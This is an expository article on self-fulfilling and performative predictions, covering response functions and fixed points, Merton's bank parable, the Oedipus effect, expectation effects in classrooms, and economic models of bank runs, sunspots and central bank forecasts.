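# Self-Fulfilling Predictions and Performative Prediction

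## How a prediction can change its own outcome

A performative prediction is a prediction that changes the probability of the outcome it is about. A forecast of a bank run is performative because depositors who read it may withdraw their money, whereas a forecast of an eclipse has no effect on the moon. Many forecasts about people can also affect their outcomes, including forecasts of elections, prices, illnesses and whether a borrower will repay. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton named the kind that makes itself come true the self-fulfilling prophecy, and illustrated it with a parable about a bank brought down by a rumour. Economists had been arguing since the 1920s over whether anyone could forecast an economy whose members read the forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave the subject its name and first formal treatment in machine learning.

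### The response function

A probability forecast assigns an event a number p between 0 and 1. Such forecasts are usually tested for calibration, which means, for example, that events given a 30% chance should happen 30% of the time. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) calls calibration indispensable to any valid forecast. For eclipses and most weather, the forecast doesn't affect the event's probability, so the forecaster only has to estimate it.

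When a forecast influences the event it predicts, the event's probability depends on what the forecaster announces, so there is no fixed probability to estimate. If she announces p, the event then has probability f(p), where f is called the response function. The value f(p) already accounts for everything else that affects the event, because it is an average over all those other circumstances, given that people heard p.

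If f has the same value for every p, the forecast has no influence. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts how the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made this distinction in 1954 between private predictions, which do not affect events, and public ones, which may. The word "public" is slightly misleading, because a prediction can affect events without being published if someone acts on it, as a bank does with its credit scores.

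The credit score is the standard example of a forecast that moves the outcome towards itself. In the version that Perdomo and colleagues give, a bank estimates that an applicant has a raised risk of default and responds with a high interest rate, which raises the risk further. To use invented numbers, suppose the applicant would default with probability 10% at the ordinary rate and 20% at the high one, and the bank charges the high rate to anyone whose forecast is above 15%. Then f(p) is 10% for every forecast up to 15% and 20% for every forecast above it. A forecast of either 10% or 20% would therefore be correct for the same person on the same day.

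Traffic forecasts can instead make the outcome they predict less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a service that predicts light traffic on a route, which leads drivers to switch to it and fill it up. Suppose the probability of a jam is f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, where p is the forecast probability (these numbers are also invented). A forecast of 10% produces a jam 82% of the time, and a forecast of 90% produces one 18% of the time. But a forecast of 50% is accurate, because it produces a jam half the time.

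A forecast is a fixed point if it is correct once it has been announced. If f(p) is the probability of the event after p is announced, this means f(p) = p. On a graph of f(p) against p, the fixed points are where the curve meets the diagonal. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses fixed points as its standard of honesty because a reader can't act on a forecast of "20%" if the resulting probability could be anything.

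Researchers use the term "self-fulfilling" a little loosely. Oesterheld and colleagues apply it to every fixed point, which strictly speaking would include an accurate forecast of an eclipse, which the forecast does not affect. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) stays closer to Merton, defining a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that causes itself to be correct and a self-defeating one as one that causes itself to be incorrect. The causal condition is worth keeping because p and f(p) can differ for two reasons. A self-defeating prediction becomes less likely to come true because it was announced, like the forecast of a clear road, whereas a forecast that nobody heeded may simply have been bad.

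### A bank run with three correct forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues build their main illustration around a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers consult the forecast when they decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces probability p, the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The announcement is correct when f(p) = p, which requires the product of the three brackets to be zero. That happens when any one bracket is zero, so at p = 0.1, p = 0.6 and p = 0.9, and nowhere else. Working the formula through for a few other announcements gives this:

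| Announced probability of a run | Resulting probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 77.2% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

The newspaper can announce that a bank run is unlikely, somewhat more likely than not, or nearly certain, and whichever forecast it publishes will be exactly right. The bank's finances are the same in all three cases, but depositors read different forecasts and so expect one another to act differently. Which forecast a predictor would announce depends on how its makers train and score it.

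The table also shows that the gap between announcement and result is small everywhere, about eight percentage points at worst and never more than 5.4 for announcements of 10% or higher. The newspaper could therefore print almost any number and look like a competent forecaster, even though its choice can move the chance of a run from roughly 8% to roughly 95%. The curve is a simplified example that real depositors wouldn't follow exactly, but the effect requires only that the chance of a run change by about as much as the forecast does.

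### When a correct forecast exists

If f is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast never produce sudden jumps in the result, then at least one fixed point exists, so the forecaster can be right. Grunberg and Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon argued this in 1954. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain Simon's version with a pencil line drawn across the square. The line starts somewhere on the left edge, at the result of announcing 0%, and ends somewhere on the right edge, at the result of announcing 100%. If the pencil never lifts or leaves the square, the line must touch the diagonal, because it starts on or above it and ends on or below it. For events with more than two possible outcomes, the forecast is a list of probabilities and can't be drawn in the square, but Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

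Continuity doesn't determine how many fixed points there are, and the bank has three. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, there is only one if, for some constant L below 1, moving the forecast by any amount moves the resulting probability by at most L times that amount. If p and q were two different fixed points, the distance between f(p) and f(q) would equal the distance between p and q, but the condition requires it to be smaller. The bank's response doesn't meet the condition around 60%, where raising the announced probability by one point raises the probability of a run by about 1.2 points.

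The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With two outcomes, a continuous response that falls as the forecast rises, as in the traffic case, has exactly one fixed point, or correct forecast, however steeply it falls. Multiple fixed points therefore require a response that rises with the forecast, steeply over at least part of the range. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that if a system reliably reports fixed points, people could try to consult it only when there is a single fixed point and it is desirable.

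If the response to a forecast changes abruptly at a threshold, there may be no correct forecast. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised example in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half, which prevents the cases.

These theorems prove that a correct forecast exists but don't show how to find it, and a forecaster rarely knows f. Perdomo shows that a learning algorithm can still reach forecasts that match outcomes on average by issuing forecasts, watching what happens and adjusting. This works even where f jumps, provided the algorithm may randomise. In his example, the true probability is one point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast, so no single forecast is correct. But a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 50% and a number just above it will be too low about half the time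 and too high the other half, and over many rounds the errors cancel.

### Accurate, influential, good

People who argue about such predictions often confuse three questions: whether the forecast was accurate, whether it helped cause the outcome, and whether the outcome was good. Any combination of answers to these questions is possible.

The accuracy of a forecast p depends on how it compares with f(p), the event's probability once p is announced. In the weaker sense, accuracy means calibration, and in the stronger sense it means low prediction error. Perdomo's coin-tossing forecaster is calibrated because her forecasts match the observed frequencies, but they stay near 50% and leave everyone as uncertain as before. If she had announced 0%, the event would have happened only 1% of the time, and her average squared error would have been 0.01 instead of 0.25. She would have been slightly miscalibrated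 but far more informative, because the announcement would have made the outcome more predictable.

Measuring a forecast's influence requires comparing f(p) with the probability that the event would have had under a different announcement, or under none. The forecaster's record does not contain that comparison. If a newspaper prints a 90% chance of a run for each of many banks like the one above, and nine in ten suffer runs, its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Perdomo makes the general point that someone who looks only at the outcomes would conclude that such a predictor was very good and did not affect the data at all. Detecting the influence requires varying the forecast and observing how the outcomes change.

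Neither of the other answers settles whether the outcome is good. Both 10% and 90% are accurate forecasts for the bank, but most of its depositors would prefer one to the other. The credit applicant defaults as forecast, partly because of the forecast, and is worse off, while the bank sees its model confirmed. If a forecast of rising infections leads officials to act and infections then do not rise, the forecast was wrong but worth having. Something similar happens in schools that use predictions to decide which pupils get extra help, the running example in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022). A pupil whom the system marks as unlikely to graduate, but who gets help and graduates, counts as an error in the system's statistics.

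### Drift and gaming

The relation between what a model observes and what it predicts can change for many reasons, and machine-learning practitioners call any such change concept drift. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) divides concept drift by cause. Performative drift comes from the model's own predictions, and intrinsic drift comes from anything else, such as people using public transport differently on weekdays and weekends. The two look much the same in data, and the usual drift detectors can detect a change but not identify which kind it is.

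They propose an experiment in which the operator sets the model's predictions aside for some incoming cases, assigns labels by an arbitrary checkerboard pattern, and swaps the labels after a fixed time. If the kinds of cases given a certain label become more common, and the growth shifts to other kinds when the labels are swapped, the labels are the cause. In simulated streams of 100,000 cases, with 50 repetitions of each setting, the method detected feedback more reliably the longer each pattern stayed in place and the stronger the feedback was. It also raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs without any feedback. The researchers find this promising, but a test with a 1% significance threshold should raise false alarms in only about 1% of such runs. They also put all of the feedback into the data themselves, so how well the method would work on a live system remains unknown. *Actions Have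 Consequences* (2026) also tests by intervention, but in the narrower case where a prediction affects the outcome of the person or thing it is about.

Gaming is the other related phenomenon. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) gives the example of a loan applicant who manipulates the details a bank looks at to get a favourable result, and *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* (2025) describes people who change what they do now because they expect a classification later. Such people respond to a known rule, before anyone has made a forecast about them. An applicant who moves money between accounts to look solvent changes the information that goes into the forecast, but she may be just as likely to default as before.

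Whether gaming counts as performative prediction depends on the definition. Perdomo and colleagues count it as a special case because their framework covers any change in the data that follows from using a model, which they describe with a distribution map from models to data. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* defines a narrower notion, outcome performativity, in which a prediction can change, for example, a pupil's chance of graduating but not her past test scores. This notion excludes gaming, and the response function f fits it because f maps the announced number to the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds the restriction that each case responds only to the prediction about that case. Car navigation does not easily fit this restriction, presumably because one driver's delay depends on what the service told all the others. For a single public forecast about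 a single road, f can include the whole crowd's reaction.

The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. A bank can make its scoring rule harder to game by keeping it secret, but secrecy doesn't help an applicant whose score has already raised her interest rate.

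## Self-fulfilling prophecy and the Oedipus effect in social thought

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, started from a sentence by the sociologist W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Merton took this to mean that people respond to what they think a situation is, and that their response can change the situation. His example is the Last National Bank, a fictional solvent bank whose president arrives one Wednesday in 1932 to find factory workers queuing for their money because they have heard a rumour that the bank is insolvent. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it, and because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, the rumour soon comes true.

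Merton described a self-fulfilling prophecy as beginning with "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a new way, which makes the false belief true. The prophet can then cite the outcome as proof that he was right from the start. Merton's main concern was race. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Shut out of unions and so out of most jobs, many of these workers took work from employers whose staff were on strike, and the unionists felt vindicated. Merton's evidence that the exclusion came first was that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries whose unions admitted Black workers.

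Karl Popper used the broader term "Oedipus effect" for any influence of a prediction on the event it predicts, whether the prediction brings the event about or prevents it. The name comes from the Greek story in which the oracle's prophecy sets off the events that fulfil it. Popper thought for a time that this effect separated the social sciences from the natural ones, but he gave up the idea because in biology, too, expectations help to produce what is expected. *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that he never reconciled the effect with the principle that all sciences share one method. The two are hard to reconcile because scientists test theories by their predictions. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that a false theory can pass such a test if its predictions are self-fulfilling, and a correct theory can fail if they are self-defeating.

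### False, believed, misunderstood

Later writers have disputed nearly every part of Merton's definition, beginning with the word "false". Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. It is hard to say whether the crowd was "really" violent before the police arrived. Biggs therefore requires the belief to be false or arbitrary. A belief is arbitrary if a different belief would have created a different reality. If the police had held back, the crowd would have gone home. This definition also covers the newspaper with three correct forecasts of a bank run, none of which is false beforehand.

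Biggs also requires that someone involved misunderstand what caused what. Merton's depositors think they are reacting to a failing bank when they are making it fail. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, which makes the expectation true, but Biggs doesn't count this case because every driver knows how the convention works. He doubts one of Merton's own cases for a different reason. White Americans who denied Black Americans a decent education said that Black Americans were less intelligent, but Biggs suspects that this belief merely rationalised hatred and fear. If so, changing the belief alone would not have changed how white Americans spent money on education, so the belief was not self-fulfilling.

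Philosophers of science also disagree about whether anyone has to believe a prediction for it to count as self-fulfilling or self-defeating, a dispute that Harel (2026) traces in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*. The most popular definition, which George Romanos proposed in 1973, requires only that the way a prediction spreads helps to make it true or false. Harel objects with the example of a scientist who forecasts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear. Editors run stories on the forecast because they guess it will interest readers, without any opinion on whether it is right, and their stories bring the total up to the number forecast. Harel excludes such cases because nobody acted on the content of the forecast. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, require only that a person or an artificial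 system treat the prediction as information to rely on. That seems the better condition for automated lending, where software can raise an interest rate without anyone forming a belief about the applicant.

King and Mertens also ask why critics call a harmful prediction self-fulfilling when they could just object to the harm. They answer that a prediction that makes itself true hides the mistakes behind it. Forecasters usually discover an error when the predicted event fails to happen. When the prediction itself causes the event, neither people nor machines get an error signal, nobody has to answer for the outcome, and the same mistake can go into the next round of predictions.

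Predictive policing is their most prominent example. Software marks an area as a likely crime hotspot, the police send extra patrols, and the patrols record more crime than they would have otherwise, even if the amount of crime hasn't changed. A forecast of recorded crime therefore fulfils itself, but a forecast of crime itself may still be wrong. In that case the police have only gathered evidence in its favour, which Biggs would class as confirmation bias.

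### Can a published forecast of a social event be right?

Merton left the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy, which he called the "suicidal prophecy", to a footnote. Economists worried about it much more. Perdomo recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because a public forecast can negate itself. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

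1. A forecaster works out what will happen if she says nothing.
2. She publishes this forecast, and the people it concerns believe it and change their plans.
3. Their new plans change the outcome, so the forecast is wrong.
4. If she publishes a correction that allows for their reaction, they react to the correction, and that is wrong too.
5. Every published forecast is therefore wrong.

Steps 2 and 3 are sometimes false because people ignore many forecasts, but the serious mistake is in step 4, which assumes that every corrected forecast must be wrong. The fixed-point arguments in Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) and Simon (1954) show that a corrected forecast can be right.

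Simon's example was elections. A forecast may draw voters to the candidate in the lead (a bandwagon effect) or to the one behind (an underdog effect). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candidate would win 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that she loses 0.4 points for every point above 50% in the published forecast. If the forecast is P, she gets 52 − 0.4(P − 50). A pollster who publishes 52% sees her get 51.2%. If he had published 51.2%, she would have got 51.52%, and if he had published that, about 51.39%. Repeated corrections converge on 51.43%, which is correct when published. If she instead gained 0.4 points for every point above 50% (a bandwagon effect), the correct forecast would be 53.33%.

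Stronger voter reactions can make repeated correction fail, or make several different forecasts accurate. Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote without a poll, and an underdog effect takes 1.5 points from her for each point the forecast puts her above 50%, and adds 1.5 for each point below. Publishing 52% then gives 49%, publishing 49% gives 53.5%, and publishing 53.5% gives 46.75%. A forecast of 50.8% would be correct, but a pollster who keeps publishing the latest result as the next forecast moves further from it each time. If voters instead follow the leader at the same rate, with a maximum shift of 8 points either way, forecasts of 44%, 46% and 60% are all correct. The candidate would have won without a poll, but she loses under two of these three accurate forecasts.

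It is unclear how much real voters behave like this. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note that published findings on the strength of both effects are inconsistent. They attribute the bandwagon effect to voters taking a mental shortcut and the underdog effect to concern for fairness.

The pollster in these examples knew the formula. Grunberg and Modigliani assumed something similar, reasoning that anyone who can make a correct private prediction must already know how people form expectations and act on them. They concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events are those of private prediction. Palacio-Vera considers this assumption demanding, because the forecaster must know every equation in the model, including how far people will believe her, which affects what the correct forecast is.

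His own model drops the assumption that she knows this and has people revise their expectations after each error. It divides people into "hermits" and "trackers". Hermits do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, while trackers do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a run. If there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't, because people then do what the forecast leads them to expect of each other.

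Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, reached a less reassuring result for economies in which people trade under uncertainty. Even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that at least one correct prediction exists "conceptually" in most self-defeating cases, which leaves open whether anyone could find it.

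### What happens when responses jump

The 1954 arguments also assume that the response to a forecast is continuous, and Harel gives reasons to think it often isn't. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can only be a multiple of 10%. Newspapers round their polls, and readers round them further. Shops charge $39.99 because they think demand drops suddenly at $40. Harel concludes that a correct public forecast may be impossible in many such cases, and that each case needs checking.

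Simon's example no longer has a correct forecast when checked this way. Suppose voters respond to the poll rounded to the nearest whole number, and the underdog effect again lowers the result by 0.4 points for each point added to the forecast. A forecast they read as 51% produces a result of 51.6%, and one they read as 52% produces 51.2%, so no published number is exactly right. But a pollster who publishes 51.49%, which voters read as 51%, misses by only 0.11 points.

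If the response has no fixed point, it must jump downwards across the diagonal somewhere. A forecaster who announces a number just to one side of that jump can come within about half the jump's height of the outcome. Rounding in a poll causes an error of a fraction of a point, whereas the social-distancing threshold in the Covid-19 example may cause a very large jump. Upward jumps do not prevent a correct forecast. By a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, a response that never falls as the forecast rises has a fixed point however much it jumps, so a correct forecast is always possible when there is only a bandwagon effect.

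Small jumps can still matter when forecasting who wins. Suppose a town has eleven voters, of whom five always support one candidate, five always support her opponent, and the last votes against whichever candidate the forecast favours. The forecast can be within one vote of the actual count, but the candidate it favours always loses.

### Forecasts that no test can fault

Perdomo's randomising forecaster, who doesn't need a continuous response, can guarantee more than a match between forecasts and outcomes on average, which is what the 1954 papers offered. Write x for what the forecaster knows about a person, p for the forecast and y for the outcome. The guarantee is that for every test function c in some chosen collection,

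|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε,

where E is the average over cases and ε is a small tolerance. A test function can pick out a group. If c is 1 for smokers over 60 who received a forecast of 30% and 0 for everyone else, the condition says that outcomes in that group match the forecasts, up to an error that matters less the larger the group is. If c is 1 for everyone, the condition reduces to the 1954 guarantee.

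For events that either happen or don't, Perdomo shows that this is equivalent to outcome indistinguishability. This means that no test in the collection can distinguish the real data from data in which each outcome is replaced by the toss of a coin weighted by the forecast. For many collections of tests, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases observed.

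The guarantee does little to ensure that the forecasts are useful, since forecasts that pass every bounded test can be as uninformative as those of the coin-tossing forecaster. Perdomo constructs a case in which their average squared error is at least as large as that of any rival model, with each rival judged on the outcomes its own forecasts would have produced. The guarantee also concerns averages over many cases, so it suits a lender with thousands of applicants much better than a pollster with one election.

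### Reactions that change

Perdomo's forecaster also needs the response to stay the same while she learns it. The philosopher Ian Hacking described a reason it might not, which he called "looping effects". In Harel's summary, experts classify people, the people learn of the label and embrace or resist it, and the class itself changes. The experts' knowledge of the class is then out of date, and their new knowledge sets off another round. Hacking called such categories interactive kinds, in contrast to indifferent kinds like electrons, which do not react to what physicists call them. His subject was classification, but a forecaster who estimates people's reactions from last year's data has the same problem.

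Harel argues that some reactions are impossible to predict because they are creative. In his example, a physicist correctly calculates that, with existing technology, an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days. An engineer reads this and invents a way to stop it. Merton had said that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not influence its orbit, and had concluded that self-fulfilling prophecy is peculiar to human affairs. Harel's asteroid is not a social object either, but someone was able to act on the prediction. Harel concludes that such effects require agents, although the theory behind the prediction can belong to natural science.

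Harel concedes that inventions are unpredictable whether or not they respond to a forecast, which weakens the example as an argument against public forecasts in particular. He calls a theory self-defeating if its predictions were true before the relevant people believed it and false afterwards because of their reaction. He prefers this before-and-after comparison to asking what would have happened without the belief, which nobody can observe. But other things also change over the same period, so the comparison alone can't show that the reaction was the cause.

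### How large the effects are

The best-known experiment on self-fulfilling prophecy took place in an American elementary school. In *Pygmalion in the Classroom*, Rosenthal (1968) and his co-author Lenore Jacobson asked whether teachers' expectations could fulfil themselves. They gave pupils an intelligence test disguised as a test of who was about to "bloom" intellectually. They then picked about 20% of the children at random and told the teachers that these children had scored as bloomers. Eight months later, according to the summary that King and Mertens reproduce, the chosen children had gained significantly more IQ points than the others.

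Later work suggested the effect was real but modest. Biggs reports a meta-analysis of many experiments that found an advantage of 0.32 standard deviations under the most favourable conditions, when researchers planted the expectation at the start of the school year. About 63% of the favoured pupils scored above the median of the rest. Experiments with trainees in the Israeli army gave a much larger average of 0.86. Biggs regards experimental figures as a lower bound, partly because teachers who had heard of the original study may have become suspicious when psychologists arrived with a list of gifted children.

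The psychologist Lee Jussim and his colleagues studied expectations that teachers had formed on their own, using data on mathematics pupils in Michigan and controlling for earlier performance. The average effect was again modest, but for African American pupils it was 1.35 standard deviations, enough to raise the predicted grade from a C at the lowest expectations to a B+ at the highest. The estimate relies on statistical controls, not random assignment, though Biggs finds the controls convincing.

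False expectations may strongly affect the pupils a teacher misjudges yet have little effect on schooling overall. Biggs cites a 2005 review by Jussim and Kent Harber, which found that teachers' expectations mostly agree with pupils' earlier test scores. This limits how often false expectations can fulfil themselves. Other research found that the effects fade over later years. In the Michigan data, differences between teachers' expectations of Black and lower-class pupils and their expectations of other pupils matched differences in earlier performance. Biggs doubts that researchers would have found the same in 1950s classrooms.

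The evidence on bank runs is similar. Runs in the panic of 1893 forced some apparently sound banks to suspend withdrawals. In the 1920s, state deposit insurance roughly halved the number of suspensions that regulators blamed on runs, though these were a small share of all suspensions. But Biggs finds little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. Studies of American banks in the 1930s, including banks in the Chicago panic of 1932, where Merton set his parable, show that the banks that failed already differed from those that survived. Solvent banks kept the confidence of large depositors, who knew more about the banks' finances, and could survive even after suspending withdrawals.

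## Expectations, multiple equilibria and central bank forecasts in economics

People forecast the economy whenever they plant a crop, set a wage or leave money in a bank, and what they expect affects what happens. Economists therefore had to include performative predictions in their models, even where nobody publishes a forecast. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, proposed what became the standard assumption, that people's expectations match, on average, the predictions of the relevant economic theory. He called such expectations rational. Because the theory's predictions depend on what people expect, rational expectations are a fixed point.

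Muth's example is a crop that nobody can store and that farmers must plant before they know its price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that buyers want 150 − 10p tonnes at a price of p dollars, and that farmers who expect a price of e dollars grow 5e tonnes. The price at which buyers take the whole harvest is then

p = 15 − 0.5e.

If farmers expect a price of $14, they grow 70 tonnes and the price is only $8. If they expect $8, they grow 40 tonnes and the price is $11. Only an expectation of $10 is self-fulfilling. Bad weather may cut the harvest by 10 tonnes and raise the price by $1, but farmers who expect $10 are right on average.

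Muth argued that if the theory forecast prices better than farmers did, someone could profit from the difference, for example by selling them forecasts, until the difference disappeared. He did not claim that farmers solve equations or that they all agree. DeCanio (1979), in *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience*, complained that economists were vague about how people would come to hold rational expectations. Whether competition drives out producers with worse expectations depends on how costly and difficult it is to form rational ones.

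Muth concluded that if expectations are rational, public predictions of the kind Grunberg and Modigliani studied have no substantial effect unless the forecaster has inside information. Telling farmers to expect a price of $10 changes nothing if they already expect it. But this reasoning assumes that only one expectation is self-fulfilling, and some markets have several.

### Two correct forecasts for one bank

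The best-known case is the model of bank runs in Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*. Merton's parable needed a false rumour and Oesterheld's newspaper an invented formula, whereas here the run follows from what banks are for. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, works through it with numbers:

1. Each of 100 people has $1 to invest. An investment is worth $1 if sold after one period and $2 if held for two.
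2. Twenty-five of them will need their money after one period, but nobody knows in advance who. Investing alone, a person gets $1 if unlucky and $2 if lucky.
3. A bank pools the money and offers $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early or $1.813 to anyone who waits. Cautious people prefer this, because it insures them against needing the money early.
4. If only the 25 withdraw early, the bank sells $32 of its investments. The remaining $68 doubles to $136, which gives the other 75 people $1.813 each.
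5. If more people withdraw early, the bank has to sell more, and less is left for those who wait.

A depositor who can wait therefore has to forecast how many others will withdraw:

| Expected early withdrawals | Payment for waiting | Resulting early withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 | 25 |
| 50 | $1.44 | 25 |
| 60 | $1.16 | 100 |
| 70 | $0.69 | 100 |
| 79 or more | nothing | 100 |

Depositors do better to withdraw early if they expect more than 56.25% of deposits to be taken out early. Forecasts of 25% and 100% both come true when depositors share them, and acting on either is rational. A run does economic damage because it forces the bank to abandon investments that would have doubled in value. A bank could prevent runs by paying early withdrawers only $1, but it would then provide no insurance against needing money early.

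Small errors in the forecast don't start a run, since people who expect 27 withdrawals still wait. Diamond concludes that a run needs a trigger that nearly all depositors see and know others have seen. A newspaper story that the bank is in trouble could be enough even if many readers know it is wrong, because they may expect others to act on it. These depositors understand why the bank is failing, so their run would not meet Biggs's requirement that someone misunderstand what caused what.

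If the bank refuses to pay out more than 25 early withdrawals, waiting pays $1.813 whatever the others do, and nobody has a reason to run. But when the number of people who really need their money early varies, a limit turns some of them away. Diamond and Dybvig show that government deposit insurance can avoid this problem, because a government can raise taxes after it sees how many people withdrew. In the simple case, the promise of insurance is enough to stop a forecast of a run from causing one, and the government never has to pay.

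### Sunspots

Diamond and Dybvig listed some events that could set off a run: a poor earnings report, a run at another bank, a negative government forecast, "or even sunspots". The last comes from *Do Sunspots Matter?* (1983), in which Cass and Shell asked whether an event with no effect on tastes, resources or technology could still affect an economy in which everyone has rational expectations. They use "sunspots" to mean events that matter only if people think they do, although real sunspots might affect harvests.

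In their model, sunspots have no effect if everyone agrees on how likely they are and can trade beforehand. Suppose sunspots would make some people richer and others poorer. The economy's total resources are the same either way, so everyone could instead have the average of what they would get in the two cases. Cautious people prefer a certain average to a gamble, so they would trade until what they got no longer depended on sunspots.

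Cass and Shell include a younger generation that can't insure against sunspots because the insurance market closes before they are born. An equilibrium in which sunspots don't matter still exists, but some economies also have equilibria in which they do. For example, people may expect one set of prices when sunspots appear and another when they don't, and both turn out to be correct because everyone expects them. They concluded that governments may have a role in steadying an economy against waves of optimism and pessimism, even if its people are rational and its markets work well.

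### How private information can leave one equilibrium

In *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, Morris and Shin (2001) objected that sunspot theories do not explain why beliefs change. Such theories also do not explain why weak banks should suffer more runs than strong ones. Morris and Shin argued that the multiple equilibria come from the unrealistic assumption that everyone knows the exact state of the bank and what everyone else will do.

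In their version of the bank, a depositor who doesn't need her money early gets a benefit of 0 if she withdraws and r − s if she stays, where r measures the return on the bank's investments and s is the share of such depositors who withdraw. If everyone knows that r is 0.6, she gets 0.6 by staying if all the others stay and −0.4 if they all withdraw, so either expectation is self-fulfilling. The same is true of any r between 0 and 1.

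Now suppose that each depositor has her own slightly inaccurate estimate of r and withdraws if it falls below some switching point. A depositor whose estimate is at that point thinks each of the others is about as likely to be below it as above it. She therefore expects half of them to withdraw, which makes staying worth r − 0.5. She must be undecided at the switching point, so it must be 0.5 when the errors are very small. A bank with r = 0.6 now survives and a bank with r = 0.4 fails, although either could have survived or failed before.

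In Morris and Shin's model, then, self-fulfilling runs would produce the pattern found in evidence from the 1930s, that failed banks were already weaker than the survivors, so this evidence doesn't count against such runs, as it may seem to. Depositors are more pessimistic about one another when their bank is weak. The bank with r = 0.4 fails because of this pessimism, although it would have paid everyone who stayed if they had all stayed.

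The argument works only if private estimates are accurate enough compared with the information everyone shares. Let α be the precision of the shared information (one divided by its variance) and β the precision of the private estimates. Morris and Shin prove that there is a single equilibrium if γ ≤ 2π, where

γ = α²(α + β) / (β(α + 2β)).

If shared information leaves a standard error of 0.1 in people's estimates of r, private estimates need a standard error of about 0.034 or less to meet this condition. A very precise public forecast can therefore bring back the multiple equilibria, because readers know what others have read. Market prices can do the same if they reveal enough to everyone.

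Public news has an unusually large influence even when there is only one equilibrium, because each depositor also uses it to judge what the others are likely to think. With γ = 1, lowering the shared expectation of r from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the switching point from 0.5 to about 0.57. Depositors whose final estimate of r falls between those two switching points now withdraw, though they would have stayed before.

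### Why a central bank's forecast is performative

A central bank, such as the US Federal Reserve, sets short-term interest rates and usually aims for low, steady inflation. Many central banks also publish inflation forecasts. These forecasts are performative because firms set prices and workers negotiate wages partly based on the inflation they expect.

In a hypothetical economy, inflation is 1% plus half the inflation people expect. If they expect 4%, inflation will be 3%. If the central bank forecasts 3% and everyone believes it, inflation will be 2.5%. A forecast of 2% is the only one that would be correct if everyone believed it. If people move their expectations only halfway from 4% to the published forecast, the correct forecast is about 2.67%.

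If people's expectations had been rational in Muth's sense, they would already have expected 2%, and publishing the forecast would have changed nothing. But central banks have inside information about their own plans. A forecast of high inflation may also signal that interest rates will rise, which tends to bring inflation down and make the forecast wrong.

Central banks' statements about future interest rates are called forward guidance, and economists distinguish two kinds. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, is a forecast of the economy and of what the bank will probably do about it. Odyssean guidance is a promise, which matters because the bank may later prefer to break it. It is named after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't change course when he heard the Sirens.

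The same guidance can have opposite effects depending on how people interpret it. If a bank says it expects rates to stay low for two years, people who read this as Delphic may infer that the bank expects a weak economy, and spend less. People who read it as Odyssean may infer that borrowing will stay cheap even after the economy recovers, and spend more. Delphic guidance gives people information about circumstances that already exist, while a credible Odyssean promise changes how the bank will respond to them. An accurate Odyssean forecast is evidence that the bank kept its word rather than that it forecasts well.

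It is hard to measure how much central bank forecasts affect the economy. If private forecasters move towards the bank's number after it appears, they may be following the bank, or both may be responding to the same news. Economists can compare market prices just before and just after an announcement, when little else is happening. That isolates the effect on expectations but doesn't show whether inflation a year later changed as a result. Morris and Shin suggest looking back once the true state of the economy is known. If public signals coordinate people, they should have affected outcomes more than that state can explain.

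### Can a public forecast do harm?

A noisy public forecast might be worse than none, since people may give it too much weight. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, examined this with a model in which people want their actions to suit the true state of the economy and to match what others do. Each person sees a private signal and a public one. In the model, gains from matching others cancel out across society, so welfare depends only on how close actions are to the truth. When people have no useful private information, better public information always raises welfare.

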